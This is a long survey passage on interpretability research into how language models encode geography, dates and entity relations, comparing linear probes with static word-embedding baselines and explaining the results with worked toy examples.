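On year of death, the entity vectors beat Pythia and come within the margin of error of Llama-2. On places, they have the same R² as Pythia but about twice its median error. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can lower it as much as many moderate ones. The equal R² therefore means that Pythia's errors are fairly small for most places and very large for some, while the entity vectors' errors are more even. With the entity vectors, half of the places are off by more than 2,448 km, about the distance from London to Istanbul. A probe on Llama-2 is much more precise, but little of the difference shows up in R².

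Barenholtz also tested two mundane explanations for Llama-2's lead. The size of its activations, 4,096 numbers against 300 for a static vector, explains little of it, since reducing them to their 300 strongest components lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02. Nor does it help much that the model receives all of a name's tokens. Averaging the vectors that Llama-2 assigns to those tokens before its first layer gives an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, much like the static embeddings. Most of the lead therefore comes from how the layers process the name.

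### Sorting by country

To see what the extra accuracy consists of, Barenholtz used a predictor that puts every place at the average position of its country. It reaches an R² of 0.96 because only 3 or 4% of the variation in places' positions lies within countries. R² on this list therefore almost entirely measures how well a probe gets the country right.

Barenholtz then measured how well predicted positions matched true positions within countries. He subtracted each country's average prediction from the predictions for its places, did the same with the true positions, and correlated the remainders. A representation containing only country labels would score 0. On the test places that GloVe covers, Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. Llama-2's 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in latitude within countries.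 Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removed everything the probe had got right within countries, but R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

Word associations suit this coarse sorting because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions. Barenholtz looked for the words whose GloVe vectors were most similar to the names of places further east, west, north or south. The eastern words included British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", and the western ones included the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". The southern words included "dengue" and "madagascar". Some of these words correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none is about coordinates.

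However, the standard probe understates what Llama-2 contains. A probe fitted to the whole world mostly learns to tell countries apart, because almost all of the variation is between countries. When Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe to the remainder, the overall R² necessarily fell, to 0.01 or less. But the new probe ordered places within countries much better than the old one, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also subtracted whatever the averaged word vectors could predict beyond country membership, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

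Llama-2 represents some of the layout within countries, capturing a little under a third of the variation there. The words in a place's name account for only a small part of that layout, though entity vectors might account for more. Barenholtz puts more weight on how poorly every representation orders places under the standard probe, but the layout within countries is the best evidence in his study that the model represents location in more detail than country labels.

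### A missing country and a missing continent

Leaving out a continent removes more of the map than leaving out a country. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and every representation failed. R² for latitude and longitude, respectively, was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors. When he left out the Americas, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152.5°, about the difference in longitude between Kansas and Iran.

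Gurnee and Tegmark's result for missing countries looks much milder, with a proximity error of 0.164 on the 70B model. The two results are compatible, partly because the gaps in the probes' training data differ. A probe trained without France can still place it by its neighbours, but one trained without the Americas has hardly any examples west of Iceland and none that show how the model represents a longitude of 98°W.

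The scores differ too, since proximity error only counts how many places are predicted to be closer to the target than the target's own prediction, whereas R² squares the size of the miss. Europe has about 29% of the places on Barenholtz's five continents. If a French town has a proximity error of 0.164, the places predicted to be closer to its true position number more than half as many as all the places in Europe. A model that knew the town was European and little else would do roughly as well, so a good map isn't needed to explain the held-out-country result.

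### What the baselines leave open

Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even of places the probe hasn't seen, doesn't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. He does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. He says that Llama-2's advantage could come from a more sophisticated encoding of the same associations or from something of a different kind, and that his comparisons can't fully separate the two.

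Barenholtz also warns that the entity vectors are not a fair competitor to a language model. They already have separate entries for places that share a name, such as Birmingham, while Llama-2 has to work out which place is meant from the name. They also come from English Wikipedia, the source of the test lists. In addition, Wikipedia2Vec trains an article's vector to predict which other articles it is linked with, and an article on a French town usually links to its département and its neighbours. Some of the geography in the entity vectors may therefore come from links that Wikipedia's editors made by hand, not only from which words occur together in ordinary prose. Barenholtz calls the entity baseline an existence proof that fixed associations attached to the right entity are enough for most of the probe's performance.

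The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and larger models may contain more than coarse sorting. But averaged vectors ignore word order, so they probably understate what word associations can provide. None of his comparisons test whether a model uses the information a probe reads from it.

He ran similar comparisons on published claims that models represent pain and emotion. Static vectors again reproduced much of the decoding, but the language models did clearly better on several tests. He recommends that anyone reporting a decoding result also test static embeddings on the same items and report the size and kind of any advantage the model has.

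### Why word counts make a circle

Barenholtz's baselines show that static embeddings contain a coarse map, but they don't explain why averaging over text should produce one. Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation with some mathematics behind it. They start from a large table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, in which the entry for words *i* and *j* is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j) ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

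- *P_ij* is how often the two words occur near each other in the text.
- *P_i* and *P_j* are how often each word occurs at all, so *P_i P_j* is how often the two would meet by chance.
- *M_ij* is zero for words that meet exactly as often as chance would have it, and about 0.67 for words that meet twice as often.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training Word2Vec approximately amounts to finding vectors whose pairwise products reproduce this table as closely as possible. With only a few hundred numbers per word, the vectors can't reproduce all of it, so they capture its strongest patterns, which are its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the words that changes only in scale when multiplied by the table, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue.

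Karkada and colleagues then assume that for some sets of words, such as months, years or places, the excess over chance depends only on how far apart the words are in time or space:

P_ij = P_i P_j × C̃(distance between *i* and *j*)

They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both words by the same amount changes nothing. After adjusting for how common each word is, March and May would co-occur as often as September and November. *M_ij* therefore also depends only on the distance, and can be written C(distance). They found that the Wikipedia figures for months and for years fit this assumption well, with the excess co-occurrence falling roughly exponentially with distance.

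The twelve months show what follows. As an illustration, let C be 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for months one apart, 0.25 for months two apart, and so on, halving each time and always counting the shorter way round the year. Now take a wave that goes through one cycle a year, with the value cos(30° × *m*) for month *m*, counting January as 0. When the table multiplies this wave, the new value for each month is a weighted sum over all twelve months. Months equally far before and after it have equal weights, so their sine terms cancel, and what remains is the old value times a constant:

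λ₁ = 1 + 2(0.5 cos 30° + 0.25 cos 60° + 0.125 cos 90° + 0.0625 cos 120° + 0.031 cos 150°) + 0.016 cos 180° ≈ 1.98

The wave is therefore an eigenvector. So is the matching sine wave, with the same eigenvalue, and so are waves with two, three or more cycles a year. With this C, two cycles a year gives λ₂ ≈ 0.98 and three gives 0.61, so slow waves are the strongest. In the general result, the vector for month *m* is

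√(2/12) × [ √λ₁ cos(30°*m*), √λ₁ sin(30°*m*), √λ₂ cos(60°*m*), √λ₂ sin(60°*m*), … ]

The first two numbers place each month on a circle with a radius of about 0.57. January is at (0.57, 0), February at (0.50, 0.29), April at (0, 0.57), July at (−0.57, 0) and December at (0.50, −0.29). December is as far from January as February is, so the months form a closed loop. Plotting the two strongest components gives a circle of months in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues found this circle in vectors they trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

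Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve. In the Wikipedia vectors the curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the huge number of articles about the wars. For geography, they worked out which patterns should be strongest if the co-occurrence of two US states depended only on the distance between their centres. The predicted patterns were gentle waves across the country, and the strongest patterns in word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B looked much the same. They had to set aside Gemma's strongest pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the others.

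This also explains why linear probes work. Latitude increases linearly from south to north, and a weighted sum of waves of different lengths can approximate a straight line, with the shorter waves sharpening the fit. Karkada and colleagues prove that under their assumptions a probe's squared error shrinks in proportion to *r*^(−1/*D*), where *r* is the number of components it uses and *D* is 1 for dates and 2 for places, so halving the squared error takes twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a probe gets the order roughly right with a few components, while its estimates of the actual values improve slowly as components are added.

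The proofs apply only to word embeddings, and the evidence that large language models behave the same way is a visual match between curves. The theory also fits some subjects better than others. Metz is about as far from Saarbrücken, in Germany, as it is from Nancy, in France, so translation symmetry requires Metz to appear in text as readily with Saarbrücken as with Nancy. Barenholtz's results suggest that being in the same country matters far more than the theory allows, and Karkada and colleagues tested geography only within the United States.

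### Months that never meet

The circle of months reappeared in the right order even after Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months, such as "from March to May". They did this by setting the table's entry for each pair of months to zero, the value for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts. The table covered 25,000 words, and each word's vector had 1,000 numbers. The products of the months' vectors closely matched the deleted entries. The researchers left "May" out when they calculated the axes of the plot because its use as a common verb distorts its vector.

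Their explanation is that the information is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that every seasonal word *i* has a time of year *t_i* when it is most common, so that its frequency at time *t* is

P(*i* | *t*) = P(*i*) × (1 + g(*t* − *t_i*))

where *g* is largest at zero and falls off on either side. Averaging over the year, two words then co-occur with a probability of P(*i*)P(*j*) times a factor that depends only on *t_i* − *t_j*. Translation symmetry no longer needs to be an assumption, because it follows from the words' shared dependence on the season, which is a latent variable, meaning something that shapes the counts without appearing among them. The eigenvalue of the once-a-year wave grows with the number of seasonal words. Deleting the months' entries changes only 144 cells of the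 table, however many other seasonal words there are, so it barely disturbs the wave.

Karkada and colleagues checked this by building vectors from a tiny table of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again deleting the months' co-occurrences with one another. The months again formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

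They suggest that geography works the same way, though they ran the deletion test only on months. If it does, Lima and Ulaanbaatar can have a definite relation in a model's activations even if no text mentions both, because thousands of other words appear more often with one than the other. A model could then pass the global layout test, at least coarsely, using only word associations. The result for months is also evidence against the purest version of the fragmented view, since even simple co-occurrence counts don't stay separate once a system has to compress them.

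### Whether the origin matters

On one reading, all of this weakens the original finding. If British spellings and the names of American universities are enough to roughly locate a town, a successful probe shows only that the model has learned how people write about places. The argument is strongest for static embeddings. A probe can read a coarse map of the world from GloVe, but GloVe is a table with one row per word. It can't compare the latitudes of two cities or revise anything when a border moves. On this reading, a map of this quality isn't evidence of an integrated picture of the world, because GloVe yields one without having such a picture.

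On the opposite reading, a system that learns from text picks up the structure of the world through word statistics, because that structure affects which words appear together. Newspapers mention Memphis and Nashville together because the two cities share a state, a motorway and often the same weather. In Karkada and colleagues' account, the vectors recover the season as a position on a circle, even though the season is never among the counts. They conclude that language models develop "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone. Feuerstein and colleagues likewise present the signals they found in commercial embeddings as a sign that the representations reflect the real world.

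Some psychologists extend this interpretation to people. Louwerse and Benesh concluded that human mental maps can come from the statistics of language, from perception or from both. Gatti et al. argue that a geographical map doesn't strictly require spatial computation or dedicated spatial memory. Most people who know roughly where Ulaanbaatar is have never been there, and it would be odd to say they don't know it just because they learned it from reading.

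The second reading seems right about where the map comes from, since a model trained on text has nothing else to learn from. A structure that came from counting words can still be accurate and useful. But this weakens the argument that Gurnee and Tegmark wanted to make. If word statistics alone produce coherent maps, finding a map in a model is no longer evidence against the view that the model has learned only a mass of correlations. The evidence has to come from whatever the model has beyond those statistics, such as Llama-2's ordering of places within countries, or from what it does with the map.

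Barenholtz proposes tests on items whose location or date differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. Stanley, the capital of the Falkland Islands, would be a good example because it has British spellings, pounds and pubs but lies at 52° south in the Atlantic. A representation built from vocabulary alone should place Stanley closer to Britain than it is. Even this test wouldn't be conclusive, since texts about Stanley also mention Argentina, penguins and the Southern Ocean, and these richer associations would put it in the right place. If a model had every association relevant to Stanley's location and could combine them, it would be hard to say what it still lacked.

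## Attributes and relations encoded the same way across entities

A model that can locate Peru can usually also name its capital, currency and language. These attributes have no numerical scale, so a probe can't turn them into a map, but a model could still encode them the same way across countries.

A model that can name the capitals of 190 countries may have learned 190 separate associations, or it may use a shared format for all of them. Only with a shared format could a researcher work out how the model gets from France, Japan and Kenya to their capitals and then apply the same procedure to Peru.

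The model has to learn each country's capital individually, since no rule predicts that Australia's is Canberra and not Sydney. Once the model has retrieved a capital, though, it represents that fact in the same form for every country.

### One matrix and one offset

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the simplest procedure of this kind. They split each fact into a subject (France), a relation (has the capital) and an object (Paris). Between the subject's activation and the answer, a model does many layers of complicated arithmetic. They asked whether, for a given relation, a single affine function could stand in for all of it:

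o ≈ W s + b

- *s* is the activation at the last token of the subject's name, in one of the middle layers.
- *o* is the activation at the end of the prompt, after the last layer, from which the model picks the next word.
- *W* is a matrix and *b* is an offset. Both belong to the relation and are the same for every subject.

In this invented example, *s* has three numbers and *o* has two. The activation for France is (3, 1, 4) and the activation for Peru is (1, 3, 2). The matrix *W* has rows (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the offset *b* is (0, 2).

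- France: (0.5×3 − 0.5×1 + 0×4, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2)
- Peru: (0.5×1 − 0.5×3 + 0×2, 0) + (0, 2) = (−1, 2)

The model has a fixed vector for each word in its vocabulary, and it scores a word by multiplying that vector with *o*, number by number, and adding up the products. Let the vectors be (1, 1) for "Paris", (−1, 1) for "Lima", (1, −1) for "French" and (−1, −1) for "Spanish". The scores are then:

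| | Paris | Lima | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Peru | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |

The same matrix and offset give Paris for France and Lima for Peru. The matrix keeps what distinguishes the two countries and drops the third number, which might encode something else, such as population. The offset makes the answer a city. With an offset of (0, −2), the same matrix would give the countries' languages, French and Spanish.

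### Estimating the matrix from eight examples

A probe would fit *W* and *b* to the right answers, but Hernandez and colleagues derived them from the model's own computation. They ran the model on a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the" and calculated how much each number in the final activation would change if each number in the activation for Miles Davis changed slightly. The table of these rates is called the Jacobian. If *F* is the model's real computation, *s₁* the activation for Miles Davis and *J₁* the Jacobian at that point, then for subjects with similar activations

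F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁)

They did this for eight musicians, each time including the other seven facts in the prompt to show what kind of answer was expected. *W* is the average of the eight Jacobians, and *b* is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. The resulting approximation underestimated how much the final activation changes from one subject to another, because the model rescales its activations along the way. To correct this, they multiplied *W* by a constant, which was 2.25 for their main model.

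A matrix with millions of entries could store a lookup table if someone fitted it to every answer. This matrix is based on just eight musicians, so it will work for a ninth only if the model maps that musician to an instrument in much the same way.

### How many relations pass

Their main model was GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. The dataset had 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Most of the relations were factual, like those above, and the others covered common sense (the colour of a banana), grammar and social stereotypes. They scored only the facts that GPT-J got right, which included 4,652 of the 9,696 facts in the factual relations.

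The first score, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the affine function and the full model rank the same word first. Faithfulness was above 60% for 48% of the relations. Simpler substitutes did worse, including an offset without a matrix and an ordinary regression on the same eight examples. The method also did poorly on the subject's vector from before the first layer. The early layers therefore have to add the attribute in a form the affine function can read, since the name alone doesn't supply it.

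The second score, causality, tests whether the model's answer depends on the part of the activation that the matrix uses. To make the toy model name Lima as the capital of France, *o* has to move from (1, 2) to (−1, 2). The smallest change to France's activation that does this is adding (−2, 2, 0), which gives (1, 3, 4). This matches Peru's activation except for the third number, which is still France's. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues calculated such changes from the strongest components of *W*, and counted a success if, for example, the model then ranked "guitar" first for Miles Davis. Faithfulness and causality were strongly correlated across relations (0.84), and causality was usually higher.

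A subject's true attribute can remain readable from the model's activations even when the model gives a false answer. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the same sentence. The model almost always repeated the falsehood. But when they applied the relation's matrix and offset to the subject's activation, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

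How well the method works depends on the layer. For the sport an athlete plays, faithfulness was high in GPT-J's middle layers and collapsed after layer 17. It didn't collapse when the sport came straight after the name, without words such as "plays the sport of". Hernandez and colleagues therefore suggest that late layers drop facts about the entity to make room for predicting the next word. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* used a different probe and also found that the linear form varies across layers, with surface features emerging early and more abstract properties peaking in the middle.

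Linear decoding failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time at any layer. In general, linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, and that it uses some more complicated procedure.

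### Easy passes

A newer model has much the same strengths and weaknesses. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, for the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. The table shows ten of these relations, and its last column gives the average number of subjects that share an answer.

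| Relation | Faithfulness | Subjects per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 0.95 | 63.6 |
| Landmark's continent | 0.92 | 189.4 |
| City's country | 0.89 | 1.3 |
| Country's capital | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| Company's headquarters | 0.54 | 4.1 |
| Star's constellation | 0.47 | 11.7 |
| Country's currency | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| Person's father | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Person's mother | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Company's CEO | 0.05 | 1.0 |

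A high score means less when there are few possible answers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the relation between landmarks and their continents because 74% of the answers are Antarctica, so a function that always answered "Antarctica" would score quite well. "Country's capital" is much better evidence because every country has a different answer, though its score comes from fewer than ten test countries.

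The scoring also counts only the first token of the answer. Rohweder and colleagues found that for 54 of the 91 people in the person-to-university relation, the model's answer was "University", so the affine function could match it without information about which university. Two relations, US presidents' birth years and election years, at first scored 1.000 because the tokenizer put a blank space before each year and the test compared only the blank spaces. After a correction, they scored 0.74 and 0.79.

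A stricter test of capitals used 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city. OLMo-3-7B named all 22 capitals correctly, but the affine function got only 12 right. It gave Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland. It did better on the nine countries from the original dataset (seven right) than on the 13 added ones (five right), which are rarer in text. So the shared procedure for capitals exists, but it works better for famous countries than for obscure ones and sometimes gives a city that is merely associated with the country. Since the full model avoids these mistakes, it must be doing more than applying this function.

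### Frequency in the training text

Merullo and colleagues tested whether frequency in the training text explains which relations pass. They used the OLMo models because their training text is public, and counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same stretch of text. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and terms. They also estimated matrices for eight versions of each model, saved at different points during training.

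A relation's causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects appeared together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the count of the subject alone and 0.59 for the count of the object alone. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together at least about 1,000 times in the training text of OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in that of GPT-J and 4,000 times in that of the smaller OLMo-1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in training also had the linear form early. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the linear form, because showing this would require retraining the models on altered text.

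Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B, with a correlation of 0.46. They counted documents instead of shorter stretches of text and compared the counts with faithfulness, which may explain part of the difference. A measure that doesn't involve the relation was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.74. They gave the model a prompt of the form "Russia is known for", used Jacobians to list the words that the activation for "Russia" makes likely, and checked how high the model's answers to questions about Russia ranked on this list. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. They interpret this to mean that a relation passes when the subject evokes the answer whatever the question, as France evokes Paris.

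If they are right, the shared format partly reflects the same word associations that produce a rough map. Words that often appear near "France" become prominent in its activation, and a single matrix can extract them. Few companies are associated this strongly with their chief executive, and few people with their mother. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not recall the fact in reverse, and the relation between a person and their mother is one of the worst in the table.

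A model can answer questions about a relation correctly without having formed a linear representation of it. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included five examples, but causality was only 44%, and a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Some star names, such as "rho01 Cnc", include an abbreviation of the constellation (Cancer), so the model may be reading some answers off the names, a method that would work only for stars.

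### Two ways to store the same facts

The failures are consistent with a model looking up some facts item by item. But the model could also be using a shared nonlinear procedure, or a linear one that eight examples are too few to reveal.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, showed in a small trained model that both kinds of storage are possible. They invented 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, assigned the answers at random, and trained a transformer with a single layer to recall them. When training could adjust the subjects' vectors, each vector became approximately a sum of its answers:

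s ≈ (vector for its first answer) + (vector for its second answer) + …

A small network picked out the answer to the relation in question. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the subjects' vectors at random values, the network could still learn every fact, but only by storing them in its weights. For 16 relations, this took vectors of at least 512 numbers instead of 128.

To check that the network in the first kind of model was not a lookup table, they froze it, invented a new set of random facts, and wrote these into the subjects' vectors in the same format. The network answered many of the new questions correctly. When the vectors were too short to hold all the facts, 84% of the first kind of model's errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as answering "the peso" when asked for a capital. For the second kind, at similar accuracy, the figure was 39%.

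They then looked for the same format in five real models, including Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 42 relations, they fitted a linear probe on hundreds of entities, compared with the eight examples that Hernandez and colleagues used, and tested it on other entities. On an independent set of facts from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the correct first token highest 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. This suggests that models encode more attributes linearly than the eight-example method found.

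However, it doesn't help with the hardest cases. The 42 relations include a company's main founder, but not its CEO or a person's parents. The relations for people are attributes such as country of birth, main language, religion and gender, which a probe can often guess from a name. The probes for people scored 0.44 before the model's first layer and 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means the right word always came first. The tests on real models also included no interventions, unlike the toy experiments.

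### Pushing a birth year up and down

For numeric attributes, a shared format can mean that every entity has a place on a common scale. Gurnee and Tegmark found such scales for dates and locations, but they needed 50 to 100 components of the activations to read them well. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found scales that used far fewer components, then tested whether moving an entity along the scale changes the model's answers about it.

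They chose six properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they asked Llama 2 about 1,000 well-known entities, with questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?". They saved the model's answer and the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They used the answer even when it was wrong, because they wanted to know how the model encodes what it will say.

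Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares regression instead of principal components. It finds directions along which the activations and the answers vary together. In Llama-2-13B, where an activation has 5,120 numbers, seven directions predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91. Every property except elevation (0.43) reached at least 0.79. In all the models, two to six directions gave nearly all of the achievable accuracy.

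The intervention added a multiple of one direction to the activations around the entity's name, in five neighbouring layers, while the model answered the question. The table shows some of Llama-2-13B's answers for the philosopher Karl Popper and for Zittau, a town in Germany. A push of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and pushes of 1 and −1 are the largest tried, set by the range found among the entities used for fitting.

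| Push | Popper's birth year | Zittau's population |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 7.5 billion |

The model's stated values mostly move in the direction of the push, but in very uneven steps. For pushes between −0.4 and −0.7, the model's answer for Popper's birth year is 1619, and with a stronger push it moves forward again to the nineteenth century. Its answer for Zittau's population goes from that of a town to that of China and then to that of the whole Earth, probably because those figures appear often in text. The direction for population seems to encode something closer to "larger" than to a number of inhabitants.

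For each property, Heinzerling and Inui tested 100 new entities and calculated the rank correlation between the push and the value the model stated, which is 1 if the value never falls as the push increases. In Llama-2-13B it was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The result for elevation is surprising because the regression predicted that property worst. A direction that predicts an attribute poorly can still control it well, so neither test can replace the other.

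Heinzerling and Inui fitted each direction in the model's activations to one group of people or places, then used it to change the model's answers about others. This is stronger evidence for a shared format than a probe's accuracy alone. But the entities were all popular, the questions were all in English, and the models are from 2023.

### Whether one fact bears on another

A shared format means that a model encodes one relation the same way across many entities. A town is easier to know well when the facts about it also constrain one another, and few of these experiments test for such constraints.

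Rohweder and colleagues found that different relations can share a matrix. They combined the matrix for a country's largest city with the offset for its capital. For the 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, this combination produced 12 correct capitals, as many as the capital's own matrix did. The offset alone produced none. Similarly, the matrix for an athlete's sport worked with the offset for the athlete's position. As in the toy example, the matrix brings out what is distinctive about the subject and the offset selects the kind of answer. This is a broader shared format than one matrix for each relation, but it doesn't make one answer depend on another. A model could use the same matrix to retrieve Canberra as Australia's capital and Sydney as its largest city, and still have no way of detecting if it gave the same city for both.

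The interventions rarely test for such dependence. Hernandez and colleagues edited a model's representation of Miles Davis so that he played the guitar, and counted the edit as a success if the model then output "guitar". They did not measure whether its answers about which of his bandmates played the same instrument also changed. Ravfogel and colleagues gave their toy model a higher score if its answers for the other relations stayed the same after an edit. That standard is right for random facts, which are unrelated, but real facts are often related, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model's encoding of real facts should reflect this.

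When Heinzerling and Inui pushed Llama-2-13B's activations along the birth-year direction, the death year the model stated also moved, with a correlation of 0.68. This could reflect integrated knowledge, since someone born sixty years later should also die later. But pushes moved unrelated properties almost as much. The average correlation was 0.58 for untargeted properties and 0.85 for targeted ones. In Llama-2-7B, the figures were 0.53 and 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model relies largely on a general small-to-large scale shared by many properties, and that the larger model also has some scales specific to particular properties.

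The death-year result is therefore weak evidence that the model connects the two dates. A better test would use facts that a general scale can't affect. If a push makes the model give 1968 as Popper's birth year, the model should no longer state that he published a famous book in 1934, or should at least have trouble reconciling the two. Heinzerling and Inui leave open a simpler version of the question, whether a model's answer to "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" depends on where the two men lie along its birth-year direction.

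## How separately learned facts come to share one geometry

Researchers can't easily tell whether a model trained on web text has combined separate facts. Its training text contains many sentences that mention both Lyon and Marseille, and nobody can list which facts the model had to infer by combining others. Several researchers have therefore used small artificial sets of facts, which lets them know exactly what a model was given and what they held back. They can then check whether a model given only facts about pairs of items learns a list of pairs or a single arrangement of all the items.

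### A list of links or a set of positions

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) call these two outcomes associative memory and geometric memory. They treat facts as a network of nodes joined by links, and train a model to respond to one node with another linked to it. Let f(u)[v] be the score the model gives node *v* after reading node *u*, and let Φ(u) be the model's vector for *u*.

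- *Associative memory.* The score is high only if *u* and *v* are linked. In the simplest form, f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where the matrix *W* is a lookup table with an entry for every link. The vectors are arbitrary labels and reveal nothing about the network.
- *Geometric memory.* The score reflects how close *u* and *v* are in the whole network, including pairs that never appeared together. In the simplest form, f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v). There is no table, because the positions of the vectors encode the links.

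Suppose four villages, A, B, C and D, lie along a road, and a model learns only that A is next to B, B next to C, and C next to D. The lookup table has a 1 for each of these pairs and a 0 for every other pair. The entries for A and C and for A and D are both 0, so they don't show that D is further from A than C is. To find that out, the model would have to look up one link after another.

We can get positions for the villages from the network's Laplacian, a table with each village's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Here its rows are (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 2, −1, 0), (0, −1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1). One of its eigenvectors is constant and puts all four villages in the same place. The first non-constant eigenvector puts them at about 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65. Multiplying the table by these positions gives 0.38, 0.16, −0.16 and −0.38, the same positions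 scaled by 0.59.

Among arrangements centred on zero with the same spread, this one keeps linked villages as close together as possible. The squared gaps across the three links add up to 0.59, and swapping B and C would raise the total to 2. A and D are at opposite ends, although no training example mentions both.

One number per village gives the right order but can't reproduce the links, because the product for B and C (−0.07) is much lower than the product for A and B (0.18). Adding a second number for each village, taken from the next eigenvector and scaled down, fixes this and places the villages at (0.653, 0.316), (0.271, −0.316), (−0.271, −0.316) and (−0.653, 0.316).

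| Pair | Steps apart | Score from the lookup table | Score from positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, C and D | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| A and C, B and D | 2 | 0 | −0.28 |
| A and D | 3 | 0 | −0.33 |

Both methods score every linked pair above every unlinked one, so both fit the training data. Only the positions score the pair A and D below the pair A and C. Noroozizadeh and colleagues use a Laplacian that adjusts for how many links each node has, which changes the scores here but not their order. The positions also give each village its highest score with itself, which a real network has to learn to suppress.

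### A railway with ten thousand lines

To find out which kind of memory a model forms, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used path-star graphs, in which paths of equal length all start at one central node and never meet again. The graphs had 5,000 or 10,000 paths and tens of thousands of nodes. Each node's name was an arbitrary token, so the name gave no clue to which path the node was on.

The training data had two parts. One listed every pair of neighbouring stations, in both directions. The other gave the model the last station on a line and asked for the route to it from the centre, but only for 75% of the lines. For the remaining lines, the model saw every pair of neighbours but never the whole route. The main model was a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch.

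The hard part of a route is the first station after the centre. Every later station follows from the one before it, but the first requires knowing which of thousands of lines leads to the given terminus. In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model only on neighbouring pairs and on this first station. On lines whose routes it had never seen, it chose the right first station with up to 100% accuracy, while guessing would succeed once in 5,000 or 10,000 attempts. Accuracy was lower on some networks but still far above chance. Mamba, a model without attention, also succeeded.

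This should be nearly impossible to learn with a lookup table. The model would have to look up the station before the terminus, then the one before that, and so on for up to ten steps, without writing any of them down. Getting part of the way would not lower the training loss, so a method that was right for nine steps out of ten would score no better than a random one, and the model could not improve gradually.

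In earlier studies, models had answered multi-step questions of this kind, but their training data made the task easier, for example by including shorter routes to practise on or routes that overlapped with the test routes. This experiment included neither. When the researchers instead listed a path-star network in the prompt, models guessed at random even if the network had only a few lines.

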